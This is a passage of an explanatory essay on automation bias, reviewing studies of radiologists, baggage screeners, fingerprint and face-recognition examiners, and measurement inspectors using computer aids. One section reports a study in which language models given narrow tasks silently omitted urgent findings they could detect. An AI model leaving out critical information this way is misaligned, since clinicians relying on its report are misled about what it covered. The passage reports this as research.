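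The software clearly raised detection in another experiment, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found before their next screening. The radiologists identified 32.2 percent of these cancers without the software and 42.1 percent with it. The share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9 percent without the software to 23.9 percent with it.

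The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from non-cancer, measured by the signal detection statistic d', was 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. Their threshold for recalling a woman, c, fell from 0.71 to 0.45. They found more cancers mainly because they became more willing to recall women. That may be worthwhile when a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary test, but asking the radiologists to recall more women could have had the same effect.

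### The American field record

American clinics adopted the software long before anyone had settled whether it helped. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for using the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The first large field comparison covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. At the seven that installed the software, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but chance could easily explain that, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. These figures give a d' of 2.15 before the software and 2.13 after it, with c falling from 0.22 to 0.07. As in the experiment with old mammograms, radiologists recalled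 more women without becoming better at telling which had cancer. In a comparison across all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists, overall accuracy was lower with the software.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disagreed with the result and critics faulted the study's design, though prominent radiologists also worried that colleagues were misusing the software. A larger follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found smaller effects. Researchers examined 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At centres that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent, the recall rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, and sensitivity did not change.

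By then clinics were replacing film with digital images, and a third comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, when they used the software, but they did not find more invasive cancer.

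The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. They detected 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves accounts for differences in skill but not in patients. If they used the software for harder mammograms, that alone would make their results with it look worse. The researchers treated the finding cautiously because it concerned a subgroup.

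Overall sensitivity barely moved in the field, but this may be compatible with the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. If software marks 90 percent of cancers and radiologists overlook 18 percentage points more of the unmarked ones, overall detection falls by 1.8 points. A gain of 2 points on the marked cancers would cancel that loss. None of the field comparisons separated the cancers by whether the software had marked them, so they can't show whether this happened. They do show that the software brought American screening little or no benefit, at a cost that had reached over $400 million a year.

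*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography (2008)* reports the best-known randomised trial of the period, which included 31,057 women and compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. That comparison was useful to programmes that already paid for two readers, but it does not resolve the question either, because it was not designed to show how the software affected a single reader's own search.

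Software that learns from large collections of labelled images has since replaced this generation. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* describes the older systems as good at finding microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, but prone to false positives. Researchers are now running trials in which newer software sorts mammograms before anyone reads them.

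Fewer false marks would make the software more useful, but would also make radiologists more likely to trust it when it marks nothing. If software marks 95 percent of cancers and only 5 percent of healthy cases, a marked mammogram in the earlier example has a 1 in 11 or 12 chance of showing cancer, so every mark deserves a careful look. An unmarked mammogram has a chance of about 1 in 3,800. A radiologist would be even more tempted to pass it quickly, and would go longer before encountering a case where that was a mistake.

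### False marks on healthy arteries

Recent software still makes false marks that an expert has to reject. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Ten scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or branch of a vessel, and the other ten had only correct marks.

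Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The researchers did not tell the radiologists what the experiment was about. They encouraged trust in the software by first showing five scans with correct marks, and told the radiologists to look at the marks before the original images.

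The false marks strongly affected the three least experienced readers, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. They rated 63.3 percent of the falsely marked places as unremarkable (a rating of 1) without the marks, but only 23.3 percent with them. For three board-certified radiologists, the share fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The three very experienced neuroradiologists rated 63.3 percent as unremarkable both with and without the marks.

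Moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" is hardly a misdiagnosis, so the change in ratings overstates the harm. The recommendations better indicate what would have happened to patients. For the same 30 judgements, the inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the marks and 21 times with them. However, each group had only three people, and all the false marks came from ten scans.

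The software also helped the inexperienced readers it misled, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the marks. A hospital might well accept some unnecessary follow-up scans to find those additional aneurysms. The whole group also read faster with the marks, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179.

The experiment does not show whether the faster reading was safe, because Kim and colleagues tested false marks but not what happens when the software overlooks an aneurysm. If the readers saved time by hurrying over unmarked arteries, the results would not have shown the danger of doing so. The readers' comments give some reason for concern. Many trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little worry about aneurysms it might miss. Some also said that having the software encourages complacency, and that radiologists should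 make a deliberate effort to check every artery.

Experience appears to have protected readers here, whereas in the mammography trial the best readers may have suffered most. One possible reason is that expertise helps more against false marks than against missing ones. A false mark draws the expert's attention to the place where the evidence against it is visible, and an expert who knows what a harmless loop looks like can dismiss it. When the machine fails to mark an aneurysm, expertise helps only if the expert keeps searching and examines the artery that contains it.

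Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Following a false mark can therefore reflect legal pressure rather than poor judgement, and more training in recognising aneurysms would not change what a reader does in that situation.

### Baggage screeners and an aid that never missed

Airport screeners look for prohibited items in X-ray images of bags, and some of their machines now draw a red frame around a suspected item. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students with no screening experience. Half of each group had an aid and the rest worked without one. Participants searched 265 images for guns and knives, with up to 20 seconds per image.

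People with the aid could switch it off, have it frame the whole bag, or have it frame the suspicious item. The aid was right 75 percent of the time and never failed to report a bag with a weapon. Its errors were false alarms on harmless bags or frames around the wrong item in a bag with a weapon. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

The aid helped the students, whose d' was 1.49 with it and 1.15 without. It made almost no difference to the screeners, whose d' was 2.33 with it and 2.29 without. The evidence that students benefited more than screeners fell just short of statistical significance for d', but it was clearer for pointing to the right item. Students located 57 percent of the weapons with the aid and 42 percent without, while the screeners' rise from 74 to 78 percent could be due to chance.

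The aid changed the screeners' decisions even though d' stayed the same. Their c was 0.43 without the aid and 0.17 with it. The average d' and c values imply that they reported about 76 percent of weapons without the aid and 84 percent with it, while false alarms rose from about 6 to 9 percent. An airport that cares far more about missed weapons than about needless bag searches might consider that an improvement.

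Screeners also agreed with the aid more often than students did. They reported a weapon in 76 percent of the bags where the aid signalled one, compared with 58 percent for students. When the aid signalled none, screeners agreed 96 percent of the time and students 88 percent. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners were better at judging the aid's reliability and used it to confirm decisions they had made themselves.

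These percentages are weak evidence of trust, however. A perfect screener who ignored the aid would have agreed with roughly three-quarters of its alarms and all of its all-clears, because those were the proportions that were correct. The screeners came close to those figures, so skill alone could explain much of their agreement with the aid. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring shifts in threshold instead. The students' lower agreement includes some disuse, since they rejected about one in eight of the aid's all-clears, which were always correct.

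The experiment also couldn't test the most dangerous kind of error, trusting the aid's all-clear when it has missed a weapon, because the aid never missed one. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommended testing an aid that does. They also noted that guns and knives were fairly easy for professionals to detect. That may be why the aid helped screeners so little in the 2019 experiment. Explosives are harder to detect, and the researchers cite a 2018 experiment by Hättenschwiler and colleagues in which automated support did help screeners detect them.

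### How hits and false alarms change the benefit

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on its own hit and false alarm rates and on how people respond to them. Overall detection with an aid is

(share of threats flagged × share of those the screener reports) + (share not flagged × share of those the screener finds)

Suppose screeners working alone detect 60 percent of explosives. Aid A flags 90 percent of explosives but also 20 percent of harmless bags. After so many false alarms, the screeners report only 75 percent of the explosives it flags. They also pay less attention to the bags it passes and find only 30 percent of the explosives in them. Together, the screeners and the aid detect 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 70.5 percent, of explosives.

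Aid B flags only 80 percent of explosives, but just 5 percent of harmless bags. Screeners trust its alarms more, so they report 95 percent of the explosives it flags. If they again find 30 percent of the rest, they detect 82 percent overall. Aid B misses twice as many explosives as the other aid, but screeners detect more with it because they act on its alarms more often.

The ranking depends on how the screeners behave, which is assumed in this invented example. If the airport made them search every bag that aid A flagged, detection would rise to 93 percent, but they would also search one harmless bag in five. If they came to report fewer than about 63 percent of the explosives it flagged, they would do worse than with no aid. An airport therefore can't predict the benefit from a manufacturer's figures for hits and false alarms alone. It also has to measure what its own screeners do after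 an alarm and after an all-clear. Real threats are too rare in ordinary traffic for it to learn much from them, so airports project fictional ones into the images.

### Findings the machine was not asked about

In the examples so far, the software missed things it was meant to detect. A tool with a narrow task can also omit a serious finding that falls outside that task, and an expert may take its clean report to cover the whole image. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested how often language models make such omissions.

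Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans from templates. Each mentioned a lung nodule, a small spot that may or may not be cancer, and an unrelated finding that needed urgent attention, such as a collapsed lung with air building up under pressure. Shin gave every description to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with each of three instructions. The first was a request for all clinically significant findings, the second was a request for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the third was an order to report only the nodule.

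The models reported the urgent finding almost every time when they were asked to report everything. The two OpenAI models mentioned it in only 8 and 9 percent of cases when asked for a work-up of the nodule, and the two Anthropic models in 48 and 53 percent. The OpenAI models still completed the work-up about nine times in ten, so a hospital that tested them only on nodules would have rated them highly.

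Under the third instruction, no model mentioned the urgent finding. This is hard to count as a failure of detection, since the models did as they were told. Shin replies that people also overlook things because of the task they have been given. In a well-known experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. The parallel is limited, because the radiologists had to find the gorilla in an image, whereas the urgent finding was written out in the text the models received. A doctor who reads only the output would still miss the finding. The problem may be easier to fix in software than in people, though, because a hospital can change the software's instructions.

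Images produced a similar result. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything in the image. OpenAI's GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs but nearly always mentioned it when describing the whole image. This suggests that the model could detect the star but left it out because of the question. Two of the twelve source images were not X-rays of patients, but excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

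More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. On a smaller set of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 omitted the urgent finding from every usable answer to the narrow instructions, although only nine comparisons were usable for the nodule work-up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 83 to 96 percent of cases, even when told to report only the nodule, so a narrow task does not make silent omission inevitable.

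Shin also had a second model compare each narrow report with the original description and point out any critical omission. It recovered the urgent finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases without one. Recovering a sentence from a written description is much easier than noticing a faint abnormality on a scan, so these rates probably overstate how well the method works. Two of the language models under test also scored the answers, and no radiologist independently checked the scoring.

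The experiment included no human readers, so it does not show how often a doctor would notice what the model left out. If the tool always omits findings outside its task, the chance that both miss one is the doctor's chance of missing it. The doctor then has no second reader for those findings, but may believe there is one. Testing the tool on more nodules would not reveal this, so a hospital would have to include scans with other serious findings and count how many of them the doctor still reports after reading the tool's answer about the nodule.

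## When the machine proposes a grade or ranks possible matches

A box on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look without identifying what is there. Many systems now also propose an answer. Some grade how suspicious a finding is, and others search a database and list the people whose fingerprints or faces most resemble the print or photo being examined.

An expert working alone usually weighs several possible conclusions against the evidence, but one who starts with a proposed answer may test only that answer, by looking for evidence that fits it. This is a weak test because the same evidence often fits other answers too.

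### Testing a single grade

Breast radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) to grade what they see. Category 1 means nothing to report, and category 2 means a harmless finding. Category 3 is probably harmless, and the patient usually returns for another scan within months. Category 4 is suspicious enough for a biopsy, and category 5 is very likely to be cancer. The grade largely determines what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis.

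Suppose software proposes category 4 for a lump, and the radiologist sees that the lump has a blurred edge. Suppose also that 80 percent of category 4 lumps and 50 percent of category 3 lumps have such an edge, and that category 3 lumps are twice as common. If the radiologist asks only whether the lump looks like a 4, the edge will seem to confirm the proposal. Comparing the two categories shows that only 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.5), or 44 percent, of lumps with this edge belong in category 4. The software's suggestion is also evidence and might justify choosing category 4, but the blurred edge supports that choice much less than it seems to.

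A proposed answer can also take more work to check than a marked location. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, points out that a doctor can check a marked location by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls the idea a hypothesis because no study in the review tested it.

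### Radiologists given wrong grades

The best-known experiment on proposed grades is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms after being told that an AI system would suggest a category for each. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

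| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist graded only two or three correctly, while the average very experienced one graded five or six correctly. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

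When the system's suggestion was right, all three groups of radiologists still gave a different grade about one time in five, which is disuse. Applied to the 40 test mammograms, the groups' percentages imply that the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62 percent correctly and the very experienced about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have given 70 percent.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but didn't compare either with unaided reading. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these radiologists would have graded 60 percent correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have graded 80 percent correctly, right suggestions didn't help and wrong ones lowered their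 accuracy by 60 points. The harm would be large in either case, but the experiment can't establish its size.

Sánchez lists other reasons not to apply the figures directly to clinics: the system was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The simulation seems the least serious, because the radiologists believed the system was real and the experiment tested how they responded to it. The error rate matters more. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong and the radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would grade 77 percent correctly overall and the very experienced group 80 percent. But they might respond differently, since people who encounter fewer errors tend to check less.

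A wrong grade also does not always cause harm. A radiologist who chooses category 2 instead of 1 has made an error, but probably not one that changes the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a more recent simulation with trainee doctors, allows for this by grouping categories 1 and 2 together and categories 4 and 5 together. It also scores the trainees' recommendations for the patient separately. Some of the errors in the 2023 experiment might not have counted by that standard.

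### Other tests of wrong and right advice

Research suggests that radiologists resist some kinds of wrong advice better than others. Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI raised false alarms, the readers kept good specificity even though they spent less time looking at those cases, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

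The readers did much worse when the AI missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity for those cancers was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Because the same readers supplied the unaided figure, this measures harm more directly than the 2023 experiment does. But the study was small, and its test set deliberately contained many errors.

A false grade may be harder to reject than a false prompt, because a reader looking at an ambiguous lump may find no clear reason to reject a suggested category 4. But the two experiments also used different readers, images and measures, so the form of the advice may not explain their different results.

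People can also give too much weight to advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what looks like misplaced trust in machines may therefore be a general difficulty in setting aside a proposed answer.

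Training in AI did not prevent the problem in another trial that Sánchez reviewed. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with access to a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

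Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on difficult written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not establish which. They would have scored higher on these cases by copying the model's answers, but they had no way of knowing that beforehand.

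Proposed assessments sometimes improve experts' work. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes a test in which 15 physicians read ultrasound images of 900 breast lesions with and without software that assessed each one. Accuracy rose from 83 to 87 percent with the software, by the usual measure in such studies, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion.

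The physicians also agreed with one another more, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Their accuracy rose as well. Greater agreement alone would prove little, because physicians who all copied the same software would agree even about its mistakes. The physicians had neither the live examination nor the clinical background, which may have made the software more useful to them than it would be in practice, and may also have made them more vulnerable to its errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that people's understanding of context helps them recognise inappropriate output.

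The strongest evidence of benefit is MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Any complacency the AI caused therefore did not cancel its benefits. However, Sánchez classes the system with those that flag findings instead of proposing diagnoses, so the trial doesn't show that proposed grades are safe.

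### Ranked lists of fingerprints

A ranked list gives an examiner several possible answers and an order of preference among them. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an examiner can run it through an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). The system compares the print, called a latent mark, with millions of known prints and lists the most similar ones, starting with the closest match and usually including a score. The examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and decides whether they come from the same finger, come from different fingers, or the comparison is inconclusive.

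*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the order of the list affects these decisions. As part of their normal casework, 23 qualified fingerprint examiners received a total of 3,680 lists containing 55,200 comparisons, and did not know they were in an experiment. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a report to the US Department of Justice, gives a fuller account and includes two further experiments.

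The researchers used 160 latent marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They inserted the true match into about half of the lists. The same matching print appeared first for some examiners and second or third, near the bottom, or last for others. The examiners had to reach a conclusion about every candidate, even after finding a match.

Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when it was anywhere else. The researchers moved the same prints between positions, so differences between the prints can't explain this. Examiners looked less at the lower candidates because of the order.

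The effect on misses was less clear. Examiners failed to identify 27.4 percent of the true matches overall. They missed 26.2 percent of those in first place, 28.3 percent of those in second or third, 31.3 percent of those near the bottom, and 26.3 percent of those in last place. Chance could easily explain differences of this size. Position mattered only in combination with time, with examiners missing more of the matches lower on the list when they made quick comparisons.

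The statistical model in the 2011 report shows how this could happen without changing the overall rate. It predicts that examiners working fast enough to miss 50 percent of lower-placed matches would miss 40 percent of those at the top. If they worked more slowly and missed 29 percent of lower-placed matches, position would make no difference. If they slowed down further, they would miss 15 percent of lower-placed matches but 21 percent of those at the top. Dror and Wertheim emphasise the quick comparisons rather than this disadvantage in the slow ones.

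The model can't show that haste caused the misses, either. Examiners may have rejected some prints quickly because they looked unpromising, and might have rejected them after a longer look too. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between time and error is only a correlation.

The examiners made false identifications in 49 comparisons, or 0.09 percent of the total, and these were concentrated at the top of the lists. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 were slips, such as clicking the wrong button, because the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list. The other 12 were also mostly near the top. Some occurred even though the true match was lower on the same list.

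Dror and Wertheim take these last errors as proof that position was responsible, since a more similar print was available further down the list. This seems too strong, because examiners judged each candidate separately and AFIS had put the most similar wrong candidates near the top. An examiner could mistake one of those for a match because of its similarity, whether or not the true match came later, and this would produce the same pattern of errors as an effect of position.

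The two further experiments had mixed results. In one, the researchers shuffled some lists so that a print's place and score no longer reflected its similarity to the mark. Examiners missed more true matches in the shuffled lists, and in the shorter lists they also made more false identifications. Because of the shuffling, this is better evidence that position matters. But in the last experiment, with new marks and 1,832 true matches, position had no significant overall effect on misses or the time examiners spent. There is therefore reasonable evidence that order affects how examiners work, but only weak evidence that it makes them miss more matches.

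### What a place on the list is worth

An examiner has good reason to pay attention to the order. Most of the matches that AFIS finds are in first place, so a candidate's position indicates how likely it is to be the match, even when the examiner sees no score. If half of all ten-candidate lists contain the true match, and it is at the top in 80 percent of those, then before looking at the prints the examiner should give the top candidate a 40 percent chance of being the match and each of the others about 1 percent.

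Suppose the examiner sees a resemblance that is 1,000 times as likely between two prints from the same finger as between prints from different fingers. Calling the top candidate a match on that evidence would be wrong about once in 670 times, but calling a lower candidate a match would be wrong about once in 12 times. It would make sense to require stronger evidence before calling a lower candidate a match, but not to spend less time looking for that evidence.

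A jury may hear that the computer ranked the suspect first and that an examiner then identified the suspect from the print. If the ranking influenced the examiner, the jury is counting some of the same evidence twice. The two are separate evidence only if the examiner judges the ridges without regard to the ranking.

A candidate's rank also doesn't indicate how strong the match is, as a good probability estimate would. The system puts someone at the top of the list even when the right person is not in the database, so the top candidate may be an excellent match or merely the best of a poor set.

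A large database makes this more dangerous, because it contains more people whose prints resemble the source's by chance. Suppose one person in a million has a print similar enough to a particular mark to mislead an examiner. A search of 3,000 people, about the size of the database in these experiments, would have a 0.3 percent chance of including such a person. A search of 30 million would include about 30. If the true source were also in the database, each of the 31 people would have about a 3 percent chance of being the source, based on similarity alone.

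A database search can turn up a fingerprint that closely resembles the one from the crime scene but belongs to someone else, as happened when the FBI misidentified a suspect after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Dror and Wertheim point out that it took a search of tens of millions of prints to find such a close resemblance. When they wrote, they had found no professional guidelines on whether examiners should require more similarity when a candidate comes from a database search.

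Comparing a mark with a candidate print can make the two look even more alike. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that examiners tend to work backwards from the clear database print to the poor-quality mark, and may then "confirm" a feature that does not exist in the mark. This is the fingerprint equivalent of testing a single grade, and it is one reason some laboratories have examiners analyse the mark before they see any candidate.

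### An arrest after a face-recognition match

Face-recognition searches work in much the same way. After watches were stolen from a shop in 2018, a search linked a still from the shop's security video to Robert Williams's driving-licence photo. Detectives put his photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked him. Detroit police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

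The contractor had seen the thief only in the video, so the line-up added little to the search. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a person comparing the photos with the same video was likely to select him too. The detectives could have looked for evidence that did not depend on resemblance, such as an eyewitness from the shop, the location of Williams's phone that day, or clothes like the thief's. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit with Williams and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone.

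Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how the information shown with such a match affects people's judgement. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the criminal, and the researchers randomly assigned them confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

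Participants rated the candidate with the machine's highest confidence score as the most similar to the criminal, at an average of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. Yet the confidence scores had no effect on whom they accused. Among the 110 people who picked somebody, each candidate received about a third of the choices.

Irrelevant information about the candidates had a stronger effect. In a second task, the researchers said that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time, and one had served in the coast guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51 percent chose the man said to have committed similar crimes. Stewart and Kukucka caution that all the men in this task were Black and all those in the first were White, so the type of information may not explain the difference between the tasks.

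Most participants accused an innocent man, 74 percent in the first task and 57 percent in the second. These figures show how readily people choose from a list that contains no right answer, even when they can answer "none of them". There was no comparison group without scores or biographies, so we can't tell how many of the errors the added information caused.

### How far experience protects

Professional face examiners might do better than members of the public, but many people who run these searches are not professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that found only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. They also cite studies in which professional examiners made errors about 30 percent of the time on simulated searches. Professionals do tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should prevent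 some false accusations.

The mammography experiment offers the clearest comparison of experience levels. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But only five very experienced radiologists took part. The experiment also included no unaided readings, so nobody can tell how much of their advantage came from skill at grading and how much from resistance to the suggestion. The aneurysm study did include unaided readings, and false marks made no measurable difference to its three very experienced readers.

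The fingerprint experiments can't show whether experience makes a difference, because all the examiners were experienced. They do show that qualified experts doing what they believed was real casework spent less time on the same print when it was lower on the list. Experience may even encourage this, since an examiner who has seen hundreds of matches in first place has learned to expect them there. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared forensic experts with novices. In that study, misleading information affected crime scene investigators as much as it affected students.

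Experience therefore seems to protect experts somewhat against a wrong suggestion when they can find clear evidence against it, but little when the evidence is ambiguous or they don't look for long. A hospital or laboratory would find it hard to tell from routine work which staff have that protection. When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists scored within three percentage points of one another, and they differed widely only when the suggestions were wrong.

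## When the machine reports a measured value

A radiologist who doubts a proposed category can look at the lump again, but an inspector who doubts a reading of 20.006 mm can't check it by eye, because nobody can see a thousandth of a millimetre. People routinely accept such readings, and they are usually right to, because somebody has already tested the instrument against a more reliable reference.

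### Why an instrument earns trust

Calibration compares an instrument's readings with known values from a reference, such as a certified cylinder. The reference is itself calibrated against a better one, and so on up to the definition of the metre. A reading is traceable if this chain is unbroken and documented. The reading also needs a measurement uncertainty, a range around it that should contain the true value with a stated probability. *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the production-engineering academy CIRP, treats a measurement as complete only when it comes with a stated uncertainty.

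Engineers usually calculate the uncertainty by the rules of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, known as GUM. They write the result as a formula, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and combine the uncertainties of the inputs:

u(y) = √[ Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ × u(xᵢ))² ]

Each term is the uncertainty of one input multiplied by how strongly the result depends on it. This version assumes the inputs vary independently.

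Suppose an inspector measures a steel shaft about 20 mm across. The scatter of repeated readings contributes 0.0010 mm of uncertainty and the instrument's calibration 0.0011 mm. The temperature is uncertain by one degree, which contributes 0.0002 mm because steel expands as it warms. Combined as the root sum of squares, these give 0.0015 mm. Doubling that gives the expanded uncertainty, 0.003 mm, and the true value should lie within that distance of the measured value about 95 percent of the time. The calculation includes only the effects someone thought to list, but for a familiar instrument on a familiar kind of part, people have had decades to find them.

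### When software learns the conversion

A conventional instrument converts its signal into a length with a formula that an engineer can write down and question. A machine-learning model learns the conversion from examples, such as camera images of shafts paired with their known diameters. This helps when nobody can write the formula, for example because the surface scatters light in complicated ways. Lanza and colleagues cite a turbine-blade manufacturing case in which an AI tool from the equipment maker Hexagon cut the average deviation in pore measurements from 0.188 to 0.036 mm.

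Accuracy varies widely between applications. Another system in the review used cameras to measure shafts about 20 mm across and had errors of around 0.5 mm, mainly because of the cameras. Some software reports values for parts that no instrument has measured. In this "virtual measurement", a model might predict the dimensions of a moulded part from the pressure in the moulding machine. Factories can use it to estimate the quality of parts they have no time to inspect, but the estimate depends on the process still behaving as it did when the model was trained.

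A learned model is still a function, so engineers can apply the GUM formula to it. One team in the review did this layer by layer for a neural network. The result shows how noise in the input affects the output, but doesn't account for errors in the model itself. A newer part of the guide does cover uncertainty from an inadequate model, which engineers can estimate in several ways. One is to train several copies of the model and use the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. However, if all the copies were trained on polished shafts, they may give similar but wrong values for a matt one.

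Another method, conformal prediction, produces ranges that contain the true value a chosen share of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new parts are interchangeable with those the engineers used to set the ranges, as if all came from the same batch. A new coating would break that condition, but the range would look as authoritative as before, like the displayed confidence discussed earlier.

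Lanza and colleagues also point out that most learned models are built as if their training data were free of error. If the instrument that supplied the diameters read 0.002 mm low, the model's predictions will be low too, and testing it on more data from the same instrument won't reveal the error. Software corrections can hide hardware faults too. One project in the review modelled 21 separate axis errors in a coordinate measuring machine, which locates points on a part with a moving probe, and used a neural network to correct the errors. Accuracy improved significantly, but the reviewers warn that users must keep verifying such a machine in case the corrections hide drift.

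The review describes many learned measurement systems that measure better than the methods they replaced. But traceability and a standard way of stating uncertainty remain open problems, so an inspector has less reason to trust the uncertainty range printed beside a learned value than one beside a conventional value.

### A bad part with a good printout

Suppose a drawing allows a shaft diameter of up to 20.010 mm, and a camera system with a learned model reads 20.006 mm with an expanded uncertainty of 0.003 mm. A reading just under the limit could belong to a part just over it, so ISO 14253-1 uses a guard band, a strip inside the tolerance limit whose width depends on the uncertainty. In the simplest version, the width equals the expanded uncertainty, so the factory accepts readings up to 20.007 mm and the shaft passes.

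If the stated uncertainty is right and the errors follow a normal curve, the chance that this shaft is too large is about 1 in 260. But a matt coating that was not in the model's training data could make the model read 0.006 mm low. The best estimate of the diameter would then be 20.012 mm, and the chance that the shaft is too large would be about 9 in 10. The printout would show 20.006 mm, plus or minus 0.003 mm, and a pass in both cases.

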